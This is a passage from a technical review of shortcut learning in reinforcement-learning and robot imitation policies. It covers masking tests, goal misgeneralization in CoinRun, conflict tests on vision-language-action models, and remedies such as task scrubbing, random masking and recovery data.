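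| Near zero | Near zero | There was no measurable reliance to explain |
| Near zero | Large | Variety made the cue useful, perhaps for recognising which layout the agent is in |

The two groups trained with the cue masked show whether the policy needs the cue. If masking it throughout training on many layouts doesn't lower performance, the policy probably doesn't need it. If it does, the cue probably provides information that remains valid when the layout changes.

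Training scores can't replace the masking step. In the linear model, all four groups perform optimally on their training levels, and only hiding the cue afterwards reveals a difference between them. Scores on new layouts aren't enough either, because a low score could come from leftover weights or from a harder circuit. R₁ and R_M are best measured on the same layout, so that layout should be included among the many used for training.

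### The experiment that the mirror needs

The researchers would train two groups of racing agents with the mirror visible, one only at Monza and the other at Monza and many other circuits. They would then black out the mirror and time both groups at Monza. If the agents use the mirror to recognize where they are on a memorized circuit, the Monza-only group should lose much more time than the other. If they use it to judge their distance from the road edges, both groups should lose a similar amount, because road edges are useful on every circuit.

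The comparison could mislead because agents trained on many circuits have seen more varied images, so a black bar may disturb them less even if they rely on the mirror just as much. The researchers should therefore also test both groups with a control mask, and compare how much more harm the mirror mask does in each group. The agents should also be about equally fast at Monza before the test, because a slow agent may have less time to lose. If all the agents get the same total training, those trained on many circuits will get less practice at Monza.

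With only four or five circuits, an agent could memorize them all and use the mirror to tell them apart. A better test would train separate groups of agents on one, two, four, eight and more circuits, then plot how much performance each group loses when the mirror is masked. If that loss fell steadily as the number of circuits grew, it would support the static-layout explanation more strongly than a single comparison would.

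### How many layouts are enough?

Agents can memorize surprisingly many layouts. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. The player starts at the far left and earns a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels, repeating the experiment five times. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and still noticeably with 16,000. The agents that did best on the new levels had trained on a different level in every episode, about two million in all.

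Song and colleagues later trained 16 network designs on 100 CoinRun levels. All scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on the training levels, but only 2.5 to 6.5 on new ones. Across the Procgen games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, a larger training set eventually improved the training scores too, so adding layouts doesn't necessarily lower performance on the original ones.

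These figures are for small networks trained from scratch, and they cover every kind of overfitting. An agent may do badly on a new level because it relied on scenery, memorized a sequence of moves, or never encountered a certain obstacle. The studies did not mask individual cues, so they don't show how many levels it takes to remove reliance on any one cue, but they suggest that a dozen racing circuits might be far too few.

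### The coin at the end of the level

Using many layouts doesn't help if the feature that matters is the same in all of them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained CoinRun agents on varied levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin placed randomly. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

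The paper calls this goal misgeneralization. In a new environment, the agent still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on, so it earns little reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. The formal definition requires the agent's behaviour to be more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of policies with no goal.

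An agent can often reach a goal without aiming for it, so its success rate can be misleading. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent did not seek out the coin, and probably touched it mostly because it was on the way.

Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels in which the coin's position was random. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test, and larger shares improved it further. Running right no longer worked every time, so agents could earn more reward by looking for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a modest change in position could also be enough. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were placed.

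In Langosco and colleagues' maze game, the agent, a mouse, had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. In the test, it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear during training, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Small variations may have had little effect because going to the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese.

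Changing the layout can also reveal which cue a policy uses. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end or just moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agents passed through it in all 114 cases, so they were not aiming for the wall. But the critic assigned the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no clear difference to its estimates. A heat map of the critic would therefore have misrepresented the actor, even though the two had trained together.

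Another game varied the proportions of objects rather than their positions. Agents earned a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need. Occasionally an agent tried to collect the keys in the inventory display at the top right of the screen.

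### Changing the picture but not the task

A new layout usually changes both the image and the task. To separate them, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, built a platform game in which they can change one visual factor at a time. Let O_ξ(o | s) be the probability that the game draws image o for state s when its visual settings are ξ. The policy's behaviour in terms of the state is then

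π_ξ(a | s) = ∫ π(a | o) O_ξ(do | s),

the average of its action probabilities over the images it might receive. The settings don't affect the rewards or how the game responds to actions. Any change in return must therefore come from a change in π_ξ, which is to say from the policy's response to the new images.

The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings, with ten training runs for each. The results show a large benefit from varied backgrounds. The table gives the fall in success rate as a percentage of the success rate with the training background.

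| Background in training | Background in the test | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple, lime and indigo | 98.9% |
| Red, green and blue | Purple, lime and indigo | 18.8% |
| One picture | A different picture | 9.6% |
| Three pictures | A different picture | −1.3% |

Training on three colours removed most of the loss, and training on three pictures removed all of it. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use each run's best score on the test settings at any point in training.

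A plain black background contains no information about the agent's progress, so the agents that failed on coloured backgrounds had not been using it as a cue. Their failures resemble the effect of leftover weights in Song and colleagues' model, where the network responds unpredictably to inputs that never varied in training. For the mirror, better driving on new circuits after varied training would therefore not prove that the original agents had relied on scenery, since only the masking losses can provide evidence about that.

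The benchmark also has a pair labelled "layout", but it changes only the colour of the platforms, from cyan to red. Success fell by 62.8%, although the agents travelled almost as far. The result shows that agents are sensitive to colour, but it does not show how they respond to a new arrangement of platforms.

### Robot datasets made of separate pieces

Robot datasets contain many scenes, but they often combine collections from different laboratories, each with its own cameras, furniture and tasks. In Open X-Embodiment, a dataset of more than a million robot episodes, Xing and colleagues found little visual variety within each collection and little overlap between collections. They call this lack of overlap fragmentation.

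Their theory treats the task-relevant factors u, such as the target's position, and the irrelevant factors v, such as the viewpoint, as random variables. Within each collection u and v are independent, but they can become correlated when the collections are combined. The measure of correlation is the normalized mutual information,

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

where I is the information that one variable gives about the other and H is entropy, a measure of variety. For two collections of equal weight with no overlap in u or v, this becomes

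Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the collections, in bits. If each collection has one viewpoint and one target position, C is 0 and the correlation is perfect. With four equally likely viewpoints and four positions in each, C is 8 and Ī falls to one third.

The formula may overstate how much variety within a collection helps. The unnormalized information I(u, v) is one bit in both cases, because an episode's viewpoint still identifies its collection. Variety makes that bit a smaller part of what the policy has to learn, but only overlap between the collections can remove it. Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit on Ī that falls as the overlap grows and reaches zero when the collections overlap completely.

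In simulation, the researchers gave three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment the instruction to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the dataset's collections. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another collection. The policies probably classified the scene as belonging to the second collection and did not use the instruction.

In controlled experiments, Xing and colleagues built pairs of small collections in which the camera's viewpoint predicted the target's position, then tested policies with the pairings swapped. More variety within each collection and smaller differences between them generally reduced the policies' reliance on viewpoint. However, more varied object positions did not help one policy that had no language input.

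Adding viewpoints could make the problem worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success rate on the swapped pairings fell to zero. The same could happen in the racing experiment. Each new circuit has its own scenery, so the policy may learn to use the mirror to identify the circuit. Showing the same bends with different scenery, and the same scenery with different bends, would help.

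Xing and colleagues tested a remedy of this kind on the real robot that had followed the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction. They added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The success rate on the swapped pairings rose from 0.2 to 0.75, and a human-assessed score for shortcut behaviour fell from 0.6 to 0. Generating artificial images from the missing viewpoints helped less, with a success rate of 0.55 and a shortcut score of 0.15. The new demonstrations also increased the amount of training data, and a control policy trained with the same number of extra demonstrations from only one viewpoint would have shown how much that contributed to the improvement.

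### A Pac-Man agent on new mazes

In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter language model to play Pac-Man on 32 mazes, in progressively harder stages. The trained model cleared 78 of 96 attempts on eight held-out mazes, whereas it had cleared none before this training. The Procgen agents needed far more training levels to succeed on unfamiliar layouts.

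The agent received each maze as text, with summaries of the current state, so the result doesn't show whether a policy that works from images would ignore the scenery. The researchers also used the same eight mazes to choose which version of the agent to report, so the figure of 78 is slightly inflated. Two earlier versions, which had cleared the maze in 77 and 61 attempts, cleared it in none of 96 attempts at the next stage, where the mazes were larger and had 192 pellets instead of 118. What the agent had learned worked in new mazes of the same kind but not in harder ones.

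The study also shows that the number of layouts in a training set can overstate the variety an agent experiences. In the last stage of training, many episodes restarted from positions saved shortly before the agent had died. In one batch the agent won all 192 games, but 132 of them began from 11 saved positions on two mazes, and 96 of those began with at most 15 pellets left. Researchers running a layout experiment should therefore record how often the agent practises each part of each layout.

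### When the track will never change

Relying on landmarks is not obviously a fault in a racing agent. If the agent will only race at Monza, the trees are a valid guide to the next bend, and a policy that ignores them may lose useful information. Human drivers also learn a circuit and use trackside objects to mark braking points. Under the narrower definition, relying on a landmark that never moves is not a shortcut.

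A fixed layout doesn't guarantee a fixed appearance. At Monza, changing the time of day was enough to make Vasco and colleagues' agents fail. A real circuit also gets new advertising boards, repairs and different weather. Reliance on landmarks is acceptable only if the landmarks will stay recognizable, so an engineer should test the changes that could occur in use. A policy that will race only at Monza doesn't need to work at Spa, but it may need to work at dusk. The reliance also matters if people cite the lap times as evidence of general driving ability, because memorizing one circuit could produce the same times.

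A drone-racing policy can be given knowledge of the track so that it doesn't have to learn landmarks. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained policies to fly mapped tracks marked by gates. A separate network first reduces each camera image to a 64 by 64 black-and-white picture of the gates, which removes most of the scenery. The policy also receives a flight plan that lists the positions and directions of the next gates. When the policy's own estimate of the drone's position indicates that the drone has passed a gate, the plan moves on to the next one.

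The researchers argue that the drone needs the plan because it can see identical views at points on a track where it has to fly in different directions. The drone completed all 75 recorded laps on three small tracks and reached an estimated 21 metres per second on a larger one. Removing the scenery worked imperfectly at one site, where the researchers had to cover part of the surroundings because the first network kept mistaking it for a gate.

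Engineers can inspect an explicit plan to see what track information the policy receives, and can change the plan when a gate moves. Verraest and colleagues hope such plans will let policies fly new tracks, but they tested the policies only on tracks used in training. If a policy trains on a single track, the plan takes only one value for each gate. The policy could treat that value as a gate number and memorize what to do at each gate, without using the distances. Training on many tracks would make the distances necessary, because the same gate number would require different manoeuvres on different tracks.

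## Setting the cue against the task, and removing the shortcut

Training on many layouts weakens the link between a cue and the right action. A conflict test breaks that link in a single scene by pairing a cue for one action with a task that requires another. If the policy follows the cue, it is relying on a shortcut. Several robotics groups ran such tests in 2026, and their results help show whether a remedy has removed a shortcut or only raised the score.

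### Crossing tasks and cues

Suppose every demonstration of task A contains cue A, and every demonstration of task B contains cue B. An ordinary test keeps these pairings, while a conflict test swaps them, giving the policy task A with cue B and task B with cue A. Xing and colleagues swapped the pairings of instructions and camera viewpoints in this way and found that the viewpoint could override the instruction.

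Gerigk and colleagues define the shortcut rate as the share of crossed episodes in which the policy attempts the cue's task instead of the instructed one, even if the attempt fails. Success requires completing the instructed task, so some episodes are neither shortcuts nor successes, for example when the robot reaches for the right object and drops it.

The shortcut rate can separate failures that look alike in the success rate. Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned several VLAs on two LIBERO tasks that involved bowls in different places, with a different camera viewpoint for each task. When they swapped the viewpoints, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 62% to 10% and π0's fell from 70% to 0%. They counted an episode as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl when it first closed. The shortcut rate was 99% for π0 but 0% for SmolVLA, so SmolVLA's failures were not attempts at the other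 task. The unfamiliar combination of viewpoint and instruction probably disrupted its movements.

The shortcut rate can be misleading without the results for the original pairings. A policy that always carries out task A, regardless of the instruction and the cue, has a shortcut rate of 50% although it uses neither. But it succeeds in only half of the episodes with the original pairings, which reveals the problem.

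Masking a cue only requires removing it, but a conflict test also requires a second plausible value for the cue, one that appeared in training and calls for a different action. For the rear-view mirror, the experimenter could substitute the view from another part of the circuit and check whether the car brakes where that part requires. If every demonstration used the same camera viewpoint, there would be no second viewpoint to substitute, and a new one would only make the image unfamiliar.

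When a second value exists, the conflict test mostly avoids the main weakness of masking, because the policy has seen each cue and each task before and only the combination is new. The effect is also larger. In the earlier example with two identical inputs, where a = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, setting x₂ to zero gave an error of (1 − α)². Setting x₂ to −s makes the action (2α − 1)s and the error 4(1 − α)², four times as large for the same reliance on x₂.

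### Different shortcuts from the same demonstrations

Whether a policy takes a shortcut depends on its pretrained vision-language network as well as its training data. Gerigk and colleagues replaced this network inside SmolVLA with others and trained each version on the same demonstrations. The original version took no shortcuts at any of the three viewpoint differences tested. The version with PaliGemma, the network that π0 uses, was the most prone to shortcuts. A version with Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average score on vision-language benchmarks, also had a high shortcut rate. A conflict test of one policy is therefore a poor guide to another policy trained on the same data.

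Conflict tests take many robot episodes, so the researchers also looked for a measure that needs none. Let h be the network's average internal signal for the action when it receives a crossed input. Let c_task be the average signal for the original pairing with the same instruction, and c_cue the average for the original pairing with the same cue. The action margin is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

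A positive m means the signal is closer to the one for the cue's task. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the action margin and the shortcut rate had a rank correlation of 0.83. The measure could help researchers choose which models to test on a robot, but it still requires crossed inputs.

### When the instruction is the shortcut

A shortcut can also depend on the instruction, which is part of the task. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs on LIBERO tasks in which a robot has to pick up a named object. Each object had a usual place in training, so a policy could learn to go to the named object's usual place instead of looking for the object.

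The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed, because success also depends on how well the robot handles the object. In the first test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object and left the instruction unchanged. Five models first closed the gripper at the requested object's original position in 796 of 800 episodes. The sixth, π0.5, did so in 121 of 200 and reached the moved object in 42.

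This test can't show whether the familiar scene or the object's name sent the arms to the old place, because both were associated with it. In a second test, the researchers kept a familiar scene but requested a different object, which was not in its usual place. The arm could go to the scene's usual target, to the requested object's usual place, or to the object itself. The table shows in how many episodes the gripper first closed at each.

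| Model | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual target | Usual place of the requested object | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly followed the scene, while the three π models mostly followed the instruction and went to a remembered place. SmolVLA had shown no shortcut in Gerigk and colleagues' viewpoint test. The two studies trained it on different tasks, but the contrast illustrates that a policy can pass a conflict test for one cue and still rely on others.

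An attention heat map would have been misleading for π0.5. When the object was moved, attention from the words naming it shifted to its new position, averaging 6.4 times the level for the whole image there, but the arm usually went to the old position.

To test whether π0.5 was using this information, Zhang and colleagues blocked each of two routes from the instruction to the action. In the grounding pathway, the object's name passes into the image signals, which then influence the action. In the direct pathway, the instruction passes straight to the action signals. When the objects were swapped, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes, by a stricter count that excluded ambiguous positions. Blocking the grounding pathway reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct pathway raised it to 64. The model was therefore using the image, but the remembered place usually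 had more influence.

In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked. From that test alone, an experimenter would have concluded that the pathway hardly matters. To find out whether the remembered place or the visible object controls the action, researchers have to test scenes where the object is not in the remembered place.

Zhang and colleagues used these measurements to correct the model's predictions without retraining it. At each step of computing a movement, the corrected prediction is v + 5v_g − v_d, where v is the model's original prediction, v_g is the contribution of the grounding pathway and v_d is the contribution of the direct pathway. On ten tasks with swapped objects, the robot reached the right object in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks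 fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The correction didn't help with the barbecue sauce, because the model's attention did not connect that name to the right object.

### Exchanging camera views in a warehouse

Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026), in *InfraVLA*, gave a simulated warehouse robot images from four ceiling cameras as well as from its own camera. The robot had to reach a goal at the other end of the building while forklifts blocked some of the aisles, in places that its own camera could not see early on. At first the ceiling cameras barely helped the robot reach the goal. It succeeded in 77.8% of 72 test scenarios, compared with 73.6% for a policy without them. It also took the shortest route less often, in 44.4% of scenarios compared with 55.6% for the policy without them.

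The policy's typical mistake was to cross to the opposite aisle when the one ahead was free. The demonstrations came from a planning program, and every crossing in them began with the same slight turn at the same spot. The researchers suspected that the policy was using its own heading to decide whether to cross, a form of the copycat problem. To test this, they paired episodes with different blockages and gave the policy the robot's own view from one and the ceiling views from the other. Its predictions followed the heading, not the ceiling views.

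This conflict test used recorded images, and the policy did not drive. The test identified the cue, but no shortcut rate was published. It also could not show how the mistake develops over an episode, because when the policy drives, a slight accidental turn changes the next image and makes crossing look like the right choice.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

A remedy can raise the overall score without removing the shortcut, or remove one shortcut and leave another. The table lists eight remedies, the main drawback of each, and how researchers checked whether the shortcut was gone.

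| Remedy | Main cost | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the mask in | Loses anything useful under the mask | Overall score (a fully hidden cue needs no conflict test) |
| Scrub task cues from the visual signals | Worse results on the original pairings in some models | Conflict test |
| Mask random tokens early in training | Too much masking hides information that the policy must combine | Conflict test with edited instructions |
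| Drop whole objects at random | Slow training, and useful objects also disappear | Overall score with a planted cue |
| Guide attention with human gaze | Eye-tracking data | Overall score with a planted cue |
| Guide attention with labelled salient regions | Labelling | Overall score in cluttered scenes |
| Learn sparse attention masks | May remove useful information | Overall score on new levels |
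| Add contrary data | More demonstrations | Conflict test, or the choice of route |

### Leaving the mask in

Permanent masking is the only remedy in the table that makes it impossible for the policy to use the cue, provided the mask hides every copy of it. The robot has to apply the mask during deployment as well as training, and somebody has to know what to cover.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to choose the mask automatically. The researchers added a symbol for the expert's previous action to the images in two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm to a target. A network compressed each image into a few numbers, ideally one for each independent feature. The researchers started the expert's episodes from random states and tested which of the first image's numbers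 were statistically related to the starting state. The symbol showed no such relationship, so the algorithm removed it from the images before training the policy.

This worked about as well as covering the symbol by hand on the pole task, but somewhat worse on the arm task, probably because the network had not separated the symbol cleanly from the rest of the image. The method would not remove a landmark such as the skyline at Monza, because the skyline's appearance on camera depends on the car's position. Even without the symbol, a policy can also infer the previous action from movement between frames.

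### Scrubbing the cue during training

Gerigk and colleagues propose task scrubbing, which leaves the cue in the image. An extra classifier is trained to identify the task from the network's visual signals alone. Scrubbing reverses the adjustments that ordinary training would make to the vision part of the network to help the classifier, so the vision part keeps changing in ways that make the classifier fail. The instruction then becomes the most stable indication of the task. The total loss is L_action + wL_task, where L_task is the classifier's error, whose effect on the vision part is reversed, and w sets the strength of that effect.

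The table shows the effect in the viewpoint experiment. Each cell gives the percentage before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs. SmolVLA-V1 is a version with an older vision-language network.

| Model | Success on crossed pairings | Shortcut rate | Success on original pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 |
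| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

For π0, scrubbing eliminated the measured shortcut with almost no loss in performance. The average for π0.5 combines two runs in which scrubbing worked with one that kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. SmolVLA's success on the crossed pairings rose by 63 points although it had no shortcut, so a rise in success does not measure how much of a shortcut was removed.

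In a real-robot test, the colour of a cup and a towel in the background both revealed the task. In 40 crossed trials, scrubbing reduced SmolVLA-V1's shortcut rate from 100% to 0% and raised its success rate from 0% to 100%, but each condition had only one training run. Scrubbing changed what the policies used, but their visual signals still contained the task information.

The researchers chose w for each model partly by its results on the crossed pairings, so the results are somewhat optimistic, and anyone who applies the method currently needs a conflict test to tune it.

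The classifier works against any visual feature that reveals the task, so another visual cue cannot easily replace the one removed. But scrubbing makes the policy rely more on the instruction, which can lead to another shortcut, memorizing a place for each instruction. A policy that had done this could have passed the crossed-viewpoint test because the bowls stayed in place. Zhang and colleagues found that with an earlier method, which strengthens the influence of the whole instruction, π0.5 reached the moved soup in 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21. Testing scrubbed policies with the bowls in new places would show whether they have the same problem. Scrubbing also needs at least two labelled tasks, so it can't help a single-task policy such as the racing agent.

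### Masking at random

Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SCAP*, first set a random 30% of the visual and instruction tokens to zero and train only the part of the model that produces actions. They then train the whole model on complete inputs.

They explain the effect with a model similar to the earlier two-input example. A visual cue and the instruction both indicate the right action, and the policy gives them weights a and d. Training on complete inputs ends when a + d = 1. If the weight on the visual cue grows g times as fast as the other, ordinary training ends with a = g/(g + 1), which is 0.8 when g = 4. Now suppose that the first stage keeps each input with probability q and lasts long enough to converge. Their equations then give a final weight of

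a = (gq + 1) / ((g + 1)(q + 1)),

or 0.45 when g = 4 and q = 0.7. If the cue flips to contradict the instruction, the squared error is 4a². Random masking therefore reduces it from 2.56 to 0.80.

The error can't reach zero, because a is positive for every q. Masking trains the policy to act without the cue, but the two inputs agree whenever both are visible, so the second stage provides no training signal that would reduce the cue's weight any further.

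The cue flip exists only in this theory. In simulated robot tasks, Lin and colleagues kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object or destination. This is still a conflict test because the familiar scene points to the old goal. Random masking reduced the share of episodes in which the robot carried out the old goal from 32.09% to 12.24%, compared with training on complete inputs throughout, and raised success at the new goal from 27.26% to 56.46%.

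Another design in the same study first trained the action part on images without instructions. It raised success on the original instructions from 54.03% to 57.19%, but the robot carried out the old goal in 35.17% of the edited episodes. The higher success rate did not show that the scene still had just as much influence.

Some tasks require using the picture and the instruction together, such as picking up the cup that matches the plate. Too much masking hides that combination. Results were similar with 20% to 40% of the tokens masked, and generally worse with more. Random masking doesn't require anyone to identify the cue, but it probably works less well against cues spread across the whole picture, such as lighting, because the visible tokens still reveal them.

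OREO, an imitation-learning method from 2021, hides whole objects instead of scattered tokens. According to *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), a network assigns codes to the parts of an image, and training randomly hides all the pixels that share a code. The policy therefore can't reconstruct a hidden object from a part left visible. Pfrommer and colleagues argue, however, that training a policy to attend to several objects weakens but does not remove its dependence on an irrelevant one.

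The scores that Banayeeanzade and colleagues publish support this objection. They trained imitators on 15 Atari games, with and without a symbol on the screen for the previous action. The better way to judge whether OREO helps with the shortcut is to compare each method's own scores with and without the symbol. Averaged over the games, the symbol lowered scores by about 30% for ordinary behavioral cloning and about 31% for OREO. OREO outscored behavioral cloning by an average of 11.3% with the symbol, which could suggest that it helps with the shortcut, but its advantage was 13.0% without the symbol.

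### Guiding or restricting attention

GABRIL, the method that Banayeeanzade and colleagues propose, uses the gaze of the people who give the demonstrations. An eye tracker records where they look, and the researchers combine the gaze points from neighbouring moments into a soft mask g. Training minimises

L_imitation + λ‖φ − g‖²,

where φ is a map of how strongly the network's last visual layer responds at each place. The policy needs no gaze data after training.

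The previous-action symbol lowered the scores of GABRIL's imitators by about 22%, compared with 30% for ordinary imitators. Gaze guidance probably reduced reliance on the shortcut but did not eliminate it. In the game Demon Attack, the symbol still reduced the score from 1,122.7 to 436.7. People also sometimes look at irrelevant things. The researchers acknowledge that GABRIL isn't designed for the copycat problem.

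Sun and colleagues used a method called Artificial Foveated Perception to steer π0.5's attention towards relevant objects. People mark the robot and the relevant objects in a frame of each recording, and software extends the labels through the video. A small network learns to predict the resulting masks, and fine-tuning then pushes the policy's attention to match them. The policy receives the whole image throughout, although the method's name suggests that it sees only the salient regions.

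Overlap between π0.5's attention and human labels rose from 0.170 to 0.934 in familiar scenes, which is unsurprising because training rewarded that match. The success rates are better evidence. On a real robot with unfamiliar objects nearby, the success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.67 for assembling a drawer and from 0.20 to 0.53 for assembling a lamp. Each rate comes from 30 trials. None of these tests set a cue against the task. A shortcut based on the relevant object itself, such as the colour of a cup, could remain because the mask includes the cup.

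Gerigk and colleagues provide another reason to ask for a conflict test. They directly reduced the attention from the action signals to the image. By their internal measure, language then accounted for more than 90% of the influence on the action in every model, yet the shortcut rate was still 68% for π0 and 79% for π0.5.

A policy can also learn what to ignore. But the network that draws the mask must work in new scenes too. If it computes the mask from the whole image, unfamiliar scenery can spoil the mask as easily as it can spoil the action. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) therefore mask the connections between pairs of image regions inside the network in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*. They add a penalty of (α − p)², where p is the share of possible paths through the network that remain open and α is the target share, usually 0.05.

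Horsch and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of several Procgen games and tested them on new levels, with ten runs per condition. In a dodgeball game, where little beyond the agent's immediate surroundings matters, the mean return rose from 3.85 to 10.95. In a maze game, where the agent needs most of the picture, it rose only from 4.88 to 5.41. With an ordinary learned mask over the input, the mean return was 4.86 in the dodgeball game and 4.49 in the maze game.

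The penalty encourages a policy to use little of the image, but doesn't ensure that it uses the part relevant to the task. Sonic's scoreboard is small, and relying on it was enough for a high training reward, so a sparse policy could depend on it entirely. The Procgen agents' better scores on new levels suggest that they dropped some layout-specific features, but don't show which ones, or whether the agents came to rely more on others.

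### Adding data that contradict the cue

Training data can also break the correlation that makes a shortcut work. Vierling and colleagues explain when a policy has a reason to use a source of information. Let A be the right action, C the ceiling-camera views and X everything else that the policy receives. The largest reduction in training loss available from using C is

H(A | X) − H(A | X, C) = I(A; C | X),

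where H is entropy and I is the information that C adds about A. While the robot drives along an aisle, its own view is usually enough and C adds nothing.

The researchers therefore recorded pairs of demonstrations that started in the same place but had different instructions or blockages, and trained more often on the moments when the paths separated. In one task, the robot had to find a named object visible only to the ceiling cameras, and these moments made up 5.7% of the data. Raising their share to half increased success from 36% to 100%, whereas a policy without the ceiling cameras reached 34%.

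It was not enough in the task with blocked aisles, because the robot's heading still predicted whether it would cross. The researchers let the trained policy drive until it strayed more than half a metre from the demonstrated path. A planner then steered the robot back, and the researchers added the return journey to the training data. In these recovery drives, a slight turn no longer predicted a crossing. Adding only six recovery drives raised success from 77.8% to 100%, and the share of shortest routes from 44.4% to 91.7%. The same amount of extra training without recovery drives left success at 75.0%.

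Vierling and colleagues also trained a separate policy without two of the nine blocking patterns, using 30 recovery drives from the other seven. On the two unseen patterns, recovery data raised success from 6 to 16 of 18 scenarios (33.3% to 88.9%). Each figure comes from a single training run, but the improvement is large. The route results are more informative than success alone, because the robot cannot consistently choose the open aisle without using the ceiling views. Swapping the camera views again after this training would directly test whether the heading still influenced the policy.

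Contrary data remove only the correlations they break. The extra demonstrations that Xing and colleagues collected removed the viewpoint shortcut, but reliance on a cue they had not varied could have survived. The warehouse and its cameras never changed, so the robot may still depend on that building's appearance. The source of the data also matters. When Vierling and colleagues started a real robot's recovery drives from staged positions instead of the policy's own mistakes, performance got worse.
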